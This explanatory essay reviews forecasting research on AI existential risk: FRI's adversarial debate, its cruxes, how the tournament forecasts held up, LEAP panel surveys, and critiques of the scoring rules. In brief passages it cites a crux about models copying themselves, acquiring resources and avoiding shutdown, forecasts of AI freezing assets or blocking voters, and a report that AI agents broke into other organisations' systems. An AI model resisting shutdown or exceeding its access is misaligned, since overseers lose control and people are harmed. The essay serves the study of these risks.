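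Readers of the tournament's results suggested simpler explanations. The superforecasters might never have properly heard the case for worrying, or the participants might have spread their effort over too many questions. In April and May 2023, FRI tested these ideas with a smaller, more intensive debate about AI alone. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the extra effort made little difference.

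### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

FRI picked 11 sceptics from tournament participants who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the worried group, FRI wanted 11 people who would probably put the risk above 10%. It first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, for recommendations, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. FRI chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how much forecasters in general disagree.

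The sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk. Most of them also questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. FRI paid for up to ten hours of work a week. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

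All the forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Like the tournament's definitions, this excludes AI takeovers that most people survive, which Ord's definition could include.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
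|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the debate seems to have had little to do with the change. Three of the six said that governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability to AI takeovers that fell outside FRI's definition, which doesn't indicate less worry. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error, but their mean forecast fell slightly, from 0.54% to 0.46%.

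At the end of the debate, the Forecasting Research Institute asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. But a reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list of the worried group's arguments left out the one the worried group had put first, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. That argument is close to Lifland's objection to Carlsmith's six steps. The sceptics may therefore have missed something, but it's no longer plausible that they simply hadn't heard the arguments.

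### What would change their minds

FRI also asked the participants to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe. Most had to resolve by 2030. With a good crux, the forecaster is unsure of the answer, and learning it would change her forecast a lot. The participants and FRI came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four longer questions, some of which expanded on the shorter ones.

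The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR tests whether AI models could be dangerous. Rosenberg and colleagues show the calculation for a sceptic and a worried participant, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
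|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To find the expected gap, FRI combines the pair's probabilities of a yes answer by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. FRI's published figure is 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%. The two estimates probably differ because FRI scores disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

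That was the study's main result. The best question anyone found would close about one point of a gap of roughly 20.

Even this modest narrowing depends on whose probability is used. With Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because if she expected the answer to lower her forecast on average, she should have lowered it already. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The two therefore converge only to the extent that Blake is right that METR probably won't find these abilities. Yael will be somewhat reassured if METR doesn't find them, but if it does, the two will be further apart than when they started.

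The same calculation can predict a wider gap. FRI asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. One worried participant, who put the risk at 30%, would lower that to 15% if they did and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. A sceptic who put the risk at 0.0000001% wouldn't change that estimate either way, and thought there was only a 1% chance that the researchers would halve theirs. The expected gap between the two participants grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

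Here are the group medians for some of the questions. The worried group started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
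| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The tournament superforecasters' median for extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The American economy grows by at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

Solving alignment in theory would remove most of the worried group's fear but would not reduce that of the sceptics, who had never put much weight on the theoretical problem. The sceptics cared more about whether AI systems actually did harm, and about progress in technologies that could kill everyone. Neither group's median moved on several popular topics, including economic growth and whether the American government would require developers to test AI systems before release.

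Events before 2030 might still bring the groups together. FRI asked about one event at a time, so nobody knows how far participants would move if several surprising things happened. The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect a more than 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or above.

### Eighty years and a thousand years

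The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below four out of ten. The median probability that at least one would occur was 40% among the worried group and 30% among the sceptics.

If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, a little over 2 percentage points would fall before 2100. So a sceptic can think AI will quite possibly do humanity terrible harm eventually and still give a low forecast for this century. But FRI lengthened the period and broadened the range of harms at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change did more to close the gap between the two groups.

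Much of the dispute is about timing, though the groups hardly disagree about when very capable AI will arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics said that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. These are reasons to expect a delay, but it's hard to see how they justify one of three and a half centuries, and FRI lists this as something it still needs to explain.

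The groups also disagreed about disasters that many people would survive. FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group's median was 32%, which is 32 times the sceptics' median of 1%. For existential catastrophe the ratio was well over 100, so the difficulty of killing the last few people explains some of the sceptics' confidence. It can't explain most of it, because the gap in percentage points was wider than for existential catastrophe.

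### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to general views about how the world works. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that rapid extinction is therefore unlikely. The worried participants started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real examples.

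FRI describes this partly as a contrast between past cases and theory, but the worried group's argument about mammals also rests on past cases. The groups chose different reference classes, and neither has a decisive reason for its choice. The comparison with mammals is imperfect because humans and mammoths competed in the wild, whereas people design and train AI systems. The comparison with a slow-changing past is also imperfect, because nothing in that past could outthink people.

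Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about which side had the burden of proof. One pointed out that nobody has ever built AGI, an economy that could run without people, or a technology that could kill everyone. Sceptics can therefore appeal to history, while worried forecasters need a long argument to explain why the future will be different. The worried forecasters may rely on such arguments because their position requires them, not because they have a general taste for theory.

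Another reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the worried group, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Failing to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is weak. This reader also suspected the worried group of bias, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. The superforecasters would have lost little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%.

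The appeal to history is a good reason to start with a low probability for any new disaster, but it is much weaker once both groups have agreed that machines will probably outperform people in nearly every field by 2100. Judges can also use a burden of proof to decide a case when the evidence runs out, but forecasters still have to give a probability, which a burden of proof can't provide.

### Whether they disagree about evidence

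*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Under this scheme, definitions and morals explain fairly little of the disagreement among FRI's participants. Everyone answered the same question, and the sceptics didn't treat their own figures as reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The main dispute is causal, about whether very capable AI would develop dangerous goals and whether people would respond in time.

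Evidence could change the sceptics' estimates. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, so that sceptic would be treating the finding as about ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Two more independent findings of the same strength would raise the estimate to about 50%. Real warning signs would overlap a good deal, so the true effect would be smaller. The sceptics mostly think that such evidence won't arrive soon.

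Other results suggest that the disagreement involves more than evidence. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This might be deference to friends, or it might be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. FRI thinks the second explanation is more likely. It also noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, and it would like to study whether personality affects people's views of AI risk. With only 22 participants, these differences between the groups are little more than anecdotal evidence.

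People can also keep their views after structured debates on subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of those scholars had run new studies together. FRI's participants had only each other's arguments and the news, so they had less reason to change their minds.

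### Looking for better questions

If the cruxes were weak because the participants hadn't thought of the right questions, a more systematic search might find better ones. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes such a search. FRI interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. It asked each for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming an earlier event had happened, and that would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. FRI turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own estimate of the risk.

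FRI compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from two public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

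The popular questions are a weak baseline, since people answer them out of interest in the events. The best of them gave the superforecasters only 0.28% as much information, on average, as learning for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The best new question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and people failing to respond effectively, gave 6.34%. Another new question gave 3.55%. It was about whether AI systems would by 2030 do things like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or stop at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

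Eight people is a very small sample, and all of them were fairly sceptical about AI risk. The experts cared more about whether alignment had succeeded, so a list of questions that suits superforecasters may not suit the experts. FRI also can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of scepticism, because nearly everyone in the study was either a sceptical superforecaster or a worried expert.

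The scores also depend on people correctly predicting their own reactions. A forecaster might say that a warning sign would multiply her estimate by ten, then find reasons to dismiss it when it appears. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

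## How the forecasters' predictions have held up since 2022

Nobody can check most of the questions in *Conditional Trees* until at least 2030, but some of the 2022 tournament's short-term questions have known outcomes. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored participants on 38 of them, covering AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172 questions in the tournament, presumably because it treats the different dates and parts of the original 59 as separate questions.

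### AI and green technology

AI improved faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the result AI systems later achieved.

| Test | What it involves | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
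| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups thought all four results unlikely, but the superforecasters were further off. Someone who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 should now trust the experts more about the pace of AI. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios in the last column would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models probably explains all four, so it is safer to treat them as a single result that favours the experts by two or three to one.

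The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate. Their errors were smaller than the superforecasters' on AI but larger on climate, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect a lot from the technology they study.

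### Accuracy across all 38 questions

Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

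The typical participant was no more accurate than a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. FRI explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule is no help with extinction, because it would predict survival every year, including the year extinction happened.

The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there is weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule, though not the trend. This is a reason to prefer a group's median to one person's guess, but taking a median mostly removes errors that differ from person to person, and on the AI benchmarks most participants were wrong in the same direction.

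FRI also divided participants into four groups by how accurately they had predicted real events, and found no significant relationship between accuracy and views on long-run risks. This weakens the suggestion from the tournament's reciprocal scores that better forecasters worry less about AI.

The accuracy scores combine AI questions with questions on topics such as hydrogen prices, so they could hide a link between skill at forecasting AI and views on AI risk. Such a link would be hard to detect anyway, because so few AI questions have resolved.

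### How much slow timelines explain

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so they may have given extinction such a low probability mainly because they thought AGI was a long way off. The survey after the tournament provides a rough check. When the superforecasters assumed that AGI arrives by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%.

If nearly all the risk comes from worlds where AGI arrives by 2070, these medians imply that the superforecasters think AGI has about a 22.5% chance of arriving by then. If they became certain that it would, their estimate of the risk of extinction would be 4.4 times as high, but still far below the 20% that Ord's figures imply under a similar assumption.

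| Superforecasters' estimate | Median | Ord's nearest figure | Ord's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 10% | 44 |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 20% | 7 |
| Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 (the 2023 panel that reviewed Carlsmith) | 6% | 20% | 3 |

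If we assume AGI is developed, the gap between Ord's estimate and the superforecasters' narrows only from 44-fold to 20-fold, because Ord's estimate rises as well. On a logarithmic scale, slow timelines therefore explain roughly a fifth of the gap.

They explain about as much of the difference between the superforecasters and the AI experts. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption (2% against 0.225%) and six times with it (6% against 1%). Extending the period to 2200 narrows the gap more, to 2.3 times (7% against 3%). This is consistent with the 2023 debate, in which the two sides disagreed by centuries about when AI would become the main force shaping the future.

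All these comparisons are loose. Ord's category is broader than extinction, and the last two rows of the table run eighty years past his 2120 deadline. His 20% also covers AI that arrives shortly before 2120 and has little time to do harm. But the superforecasters had to assume that AI arrives by 2070, at least thirty years before the earlier deadline of 2100.

The survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of human extinction after AGI arrives, without specifying that AI must be the cause. The superforecasters' 1% answer matched their tournament median for extinction by 2100 from all causes. If they took the question literally, the assumption that AGI arrives may not have raised their estimate of the total risk at all. Most of them probably took the question to be about AI, but the 1% may still include some risk from other causes.

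The definition of AGI was demanding, requiring either cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour or AI that transformed the world as profoundly. FRI also asked about "transformative AI", which it defined as AI that accompanies a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. The superforecasters gave the same medians for both, but the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3% for transformative AI and 6% for AGI. Perhaps the experts thought that AI could produce extraordinary growth while people still did some of the work.

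### Superforecasters move ahead of the experts

The superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than they did in 2022. The evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI has surveyed repeatedly since June 2025. The panel includes more than 300 experts, among them computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, as well as about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

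The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the eighth wave of its survey in April and May 2026. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes one question about METR's tests, which measure how long a software task an AI model can complete. The median superforecaster expected that by 2028 a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037.

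Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Together, the superforecasters' two answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 20%, though under a different definition.

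The superforecasters have also raised their estimates of AI's importance more than the experts have. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their original answer.

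*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether earlier dates for AGI reflect real progress or an old habit of placing it 15 to 25 years away. The panel's medians of 2047 and 2050 are 21 and 24 years after the survey, so they could reflect the same habit. METR's results are better evidence of real progress. Both groups expected the longest tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

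Expecting AGI sooner should not by itself raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction very much. If they now put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 60%, as the experts' answers imply for 2065, and still put the risk of extinction if AGI arrives at 1%, that contributes 0.6% to the total, about two and a half times what they gave after the tournament. To reach Ord's 10%, they would also have to raise their estimate of the risk if AGI arrives.

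### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

FRI asked about catastrophe in LEAP's ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Forecasters considered two scenarios for AI progress by 2030: a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. "Catastrophe" had the same meaning as in the tournament.

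The table compares the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) with the tournament's medians, which weren't conditional on any particular rate of progress.

| Median chance of a catastrophe from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
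| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The LEAP experts give a lower figure for 2100 than the tournament's AI experts did, even when they assume that AI surpasses the best humans by 2030. If their overall estimate is between 2% and 10%, they are clearly less worried than the earlier group, despite four years of unexpectedly fast progress. The panels contain different people, so the difference doesn't show that anyone became less worried, but it does support the suspicion that the tournament attracted experts who were unusually concerned about AI.

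FRI's summary gives only the experts' medians for these questions, so it doesn't show whether the superforecasters' estimate has changed from 2.13%. It does give both groups' answers about smaller disasters. The median superforecaster saw a 70% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. The superforecasters expect serious accidents, as did the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises, so they are not generally complacent about AI.

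The LEAP experts' figure for catastrophe under rapid progress is hard to compare with Ord's 20%. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. If the same ratio applied to the LEAP experts, a 10% chance of catastrophe would mean a 2.5% chance of extinction. But Ord would also count a permanent AI takeover that killed few people, and the LEAP experts weren't asked about that.

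Preventing rapid progress might not reduce the risk by eight percentage points, because the difference between two conditional probabilities isn't necessarily the effect of the condition. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this problem in conditional forecasts generally. Forecasters may think rapid progress is most likely if companies are racing each other and governments are doing little to regulate them. Some of the eight points could come from the racing and weak regulation, which slower progress might not fix. The panelists do see speed itself as dangerous, however. Both optimists and pessimists wrote in their explanations that faster progress leaves less time to adapt.

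The forecasters may also have found the rapid scenario hard to imagine. In the next wave, FRI asked what economic growth would be in 2050 under different rates of AI progress. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5% a year if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. That is a modest effect for AI that surpassed the best workers at everything twenty years earlier. The experts may have good reasons to expect obstacles, such as regulation or a shortage of materials. But if they were picturing a weaker technology, their 10% estimate for catastrophe may be too low for the scenario FRI described.

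The ninth wave closed a month before AI companies disclosed in July 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The tenth wave ran from 16 June to 7 July and covered the benefits of AI, so it has no newer estimates of catastrophe.

### A vote share reported as a probability

In November 2025, FRI misreported one of LEAP's early results when it announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) quotes the survey question, which asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030, not how likely rapid progress was.

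A forecaster who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" and that most of the others will choose "moderate" should answer 23%, even though she thinks there is no chance that "rapid" will be the most popular choice. Another forecaster, who expects the panel to be unanimous but doesn't know which option it will choose, should also answer 23% if he gives "rapid" a 23% chance.

An option needs more than a third of the votes to beat two others. Someone who expects "rapid" to get 23% on average could therefore give it any chance of winning up to about 69%. The published answers don't narrow that range. FRI corrected the wording after readers pointed out the problem, and its report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

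The scenarios were also open to misunderstanding. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* notes that even the slow scenario included a claim about household robots that forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect to come true until mid-2032. A panelist who expected less than that by 2030 would still have had to choose "slow", because it was the lowest option.

Summaries can mislead even when the question is clear. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment disputes the claim in FRI's post on the fifth wave that superforecasters were "bullish" about AI beating them at forecasting, and says the full report is more nuanced. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but readers can check its complaint against the report.

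### From benchmarks to extinction

The forecasters' errors on benchmarks are direct evidence of how well they judged the speed of AI progress. The errors may also be evidence of how well the forecasters judge AI in general, but even on generous assumptions, this wouldn't change an estimate of extinction risk very much.

A reader who gave the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts equal weight in 2022 would have averaged their medians of 0.38% and 3% to get an estimate of about 1.7%. Suppose she now treats the benchmark results as favouring the experts by 2.5 to 1, and assumes that skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over completely to forecasting extinction. She should then give the experts about 71% of the weight, which raises her estimate to about 2.2%. Ignoring the superforecasters altogether would raise it only to 3%.

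Skill at forecasting AI progress probably doesn't carry over completely to forecasting catastrophe. Whether a model wins a gold medal depends on research, computing power and money, but whether AI kills everyone also depends on what goals it has, whether people notice the danger and how governments respond. AI forecasting systems provide a loose parallel. Astral Codex Ten reports that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier.

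On the other hand, both groups underestimated AI progress, so the right correction might be an estimate above the experts' 3%. Anyone who thinks fast progress is dangerous in itself has some reason to go higher. But the benchmark results don't indicate how much higher, and they are as consistent with 4% as with 20%.

The 2030 questions will give a clearer test of the timelines. The superforecasters put the chance that Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists at 1%, and the experts put it at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

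Questions about accidents and people's reactions to them bear more directly on extinction. The LEAP superforecasters' answers imply about a one in six chance that AI will cause a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths or $100 billion by 2031. The superforecasters and the experts both gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

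Even these questions can miss relevant evidence. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute said this didn't count as restricting a release because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who expects governments to react to dangerous AI could reasonably take the suspension as evidence for her view, but it wouldn't improve her score.

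## The argument that no such probability should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore every published probability of AI catastrophe, however carefully someone produced it. Their argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from July 2024, has five steps:

- A forecaster can support a probability with past cases, a theory or personal judgment.
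- AI catastrophe has no past cases and no theory, so only judgment remains.
- People's judgments differ by a factor of 100 or more.
- No track record can show whose judgment is good.
- A state that restricts people's freedom must give them reasons they couldn't reasonably reject.

They conclude that a state can't justify restricting AI development by citing such a probability.

The third step relies on the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found only the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models.

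The last step of the argument is about why guesses matter more in politics than elsewhere. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anyone an explanation, because people can ignore the odds. But if a government bans companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, it deprives people of models they would have used, and they can fairly ask it to justify the ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to these forecasts as research or as a help to private decisions. They also want governments to use forecasts of outcomes such as job losses, where forecasters can build up a track record. If they had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts, but they think even the superforecasters' 0.38% may be far too high and that nobody can tell. So a critic who accepts their argument can't also use that figure to show that Ord's 10% is wrong.

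### Two ways to score a forecast

The fourth step depends on how people measure forecasting skill. Two common measures are the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

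| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if the event happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.00000001 | −9.21 | −0.0001 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | Minus infinity | 0 |

Under both rules, a forecaster who believes 70% gets her best expected score by saying 70%. But if a rare event doesn't happen, someone who said 1% scores only about 0.01 worse on the logarithmic rule than someone who said 0.01%. The score for a single 70% forecast varies by more than 80 times that amount depending on whether the event happens.

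### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G does the same but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is clearly better, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing this in the logarithmic scores, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

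G's minimum affects only one forecast in a hundred, and it makes little difference even there. If ε is the minimum (0.01), F's average advantage per forecast is roughly ε² on the logarithmic score and ε³ on the Brier score. Luck gives each forecaster's scores a variance of about 0.1, and averaging over N forecasts reduces this noise to √(0.1/N). For the noise to be smaller than ε², N must be around 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, and for it to be smaller than ε³, N must be around 1/ε⁶, or 10¹².

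These figures assume that F and G forecast "two different sets of events", so one may score better because its events were easier to forecast. If F and G answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on 99% of them, and luck on those questions affects both scores equally.

Only the questions with a true probability p below ε can then separate them. On such a question, F's expected advantage on the logarithmic score is

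p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

F's average advantage over all the questions is about ε²/4, or 0.000025. The variance of the gap between the two scores is also about ε²/4, which is thousands of times smaller than 0.1. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the average advantage has to be about 1.645 times the standard deviation of the average gap. This requires N = 1.645² × 4/ε², or about 108,000 questions.

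So about 100,000 shared questions are enough, roughly a thousandth of the published figure. With the Brier score, about 80,000 are enough, so it is no longer at a disadvantage.

Only about 1,000 of those 100,000 questions would have a true probability below 1%, and they would provide all the information. If every question had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough.

G also exaggerates only mildly, saying 1% for events with an average chance of 0.5%. A forecaster who kept saying 1% about one-in-a-million events would be easier to detect, because if the 1% forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of 300 independent events happened. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimates of rare events "simply empirically undetectable".

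They are right about the records that exist, though, since FRI has scored tournament participants on only 38 questions. Even someone who had forecast a thousand rare events well might be bad at forecasting extinction from AI. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, nobody would believe a brilliant election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

### Whether the estimates are too high

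Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the estimates are probably too high. One reason they give is that a forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, as the table shows. No later forecasts can make up for that, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range.

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor say more exactly that she should report her mean. Suppose she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.01% or 1%. Her mean is 0.34%, although her median is 0.01%. They suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a "true belief". But 0.34% is the probability she should use when betting on the event or deciding how much to spend on preventing it, so it isn't inflated. The same reasoning favoured the arithmetic mean in the dispute over the Future Fund's grants.

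The scoring rule also can't explain the headline figures. Nobody scored Ord's or Carlsmith's estimates, and for dates after 2030 the tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. If someone did use the logarithmic score for human extinction, a forecaster who said 0% would incur the infinite penalty only if everyone were dead. A forecaster who cared only about her score should therefore say 0%, so this incentive would push estimates down.

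Their other reason is selection bias, which may well affect AI researchers but applies less to the superforecasters, since few of those in the tournament had been to an effective altruism meetup.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find these less persuasive, and leave them out because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for deciding whether a government has justified a ban, but it isn't evidence of whether the estimates are too high or too low, and anyone who looks only for reasons they might be too high will conclude that they are.

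The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers errors in both directions.

| Source of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Made-up numbers | A guess at Tanzania's population adds some information, but it is still a guess |
| Uninformative data | Records of past terrorist attacks are a poor guide to an attack that kills everyone |
| No natural limits | Most people can place Tanzania's population within about five orders of magnitude, but a probability of extinction could be almost anything |
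| Anchoring | The public's estimates fell enormously when FRI asked for odds instead of percentages |
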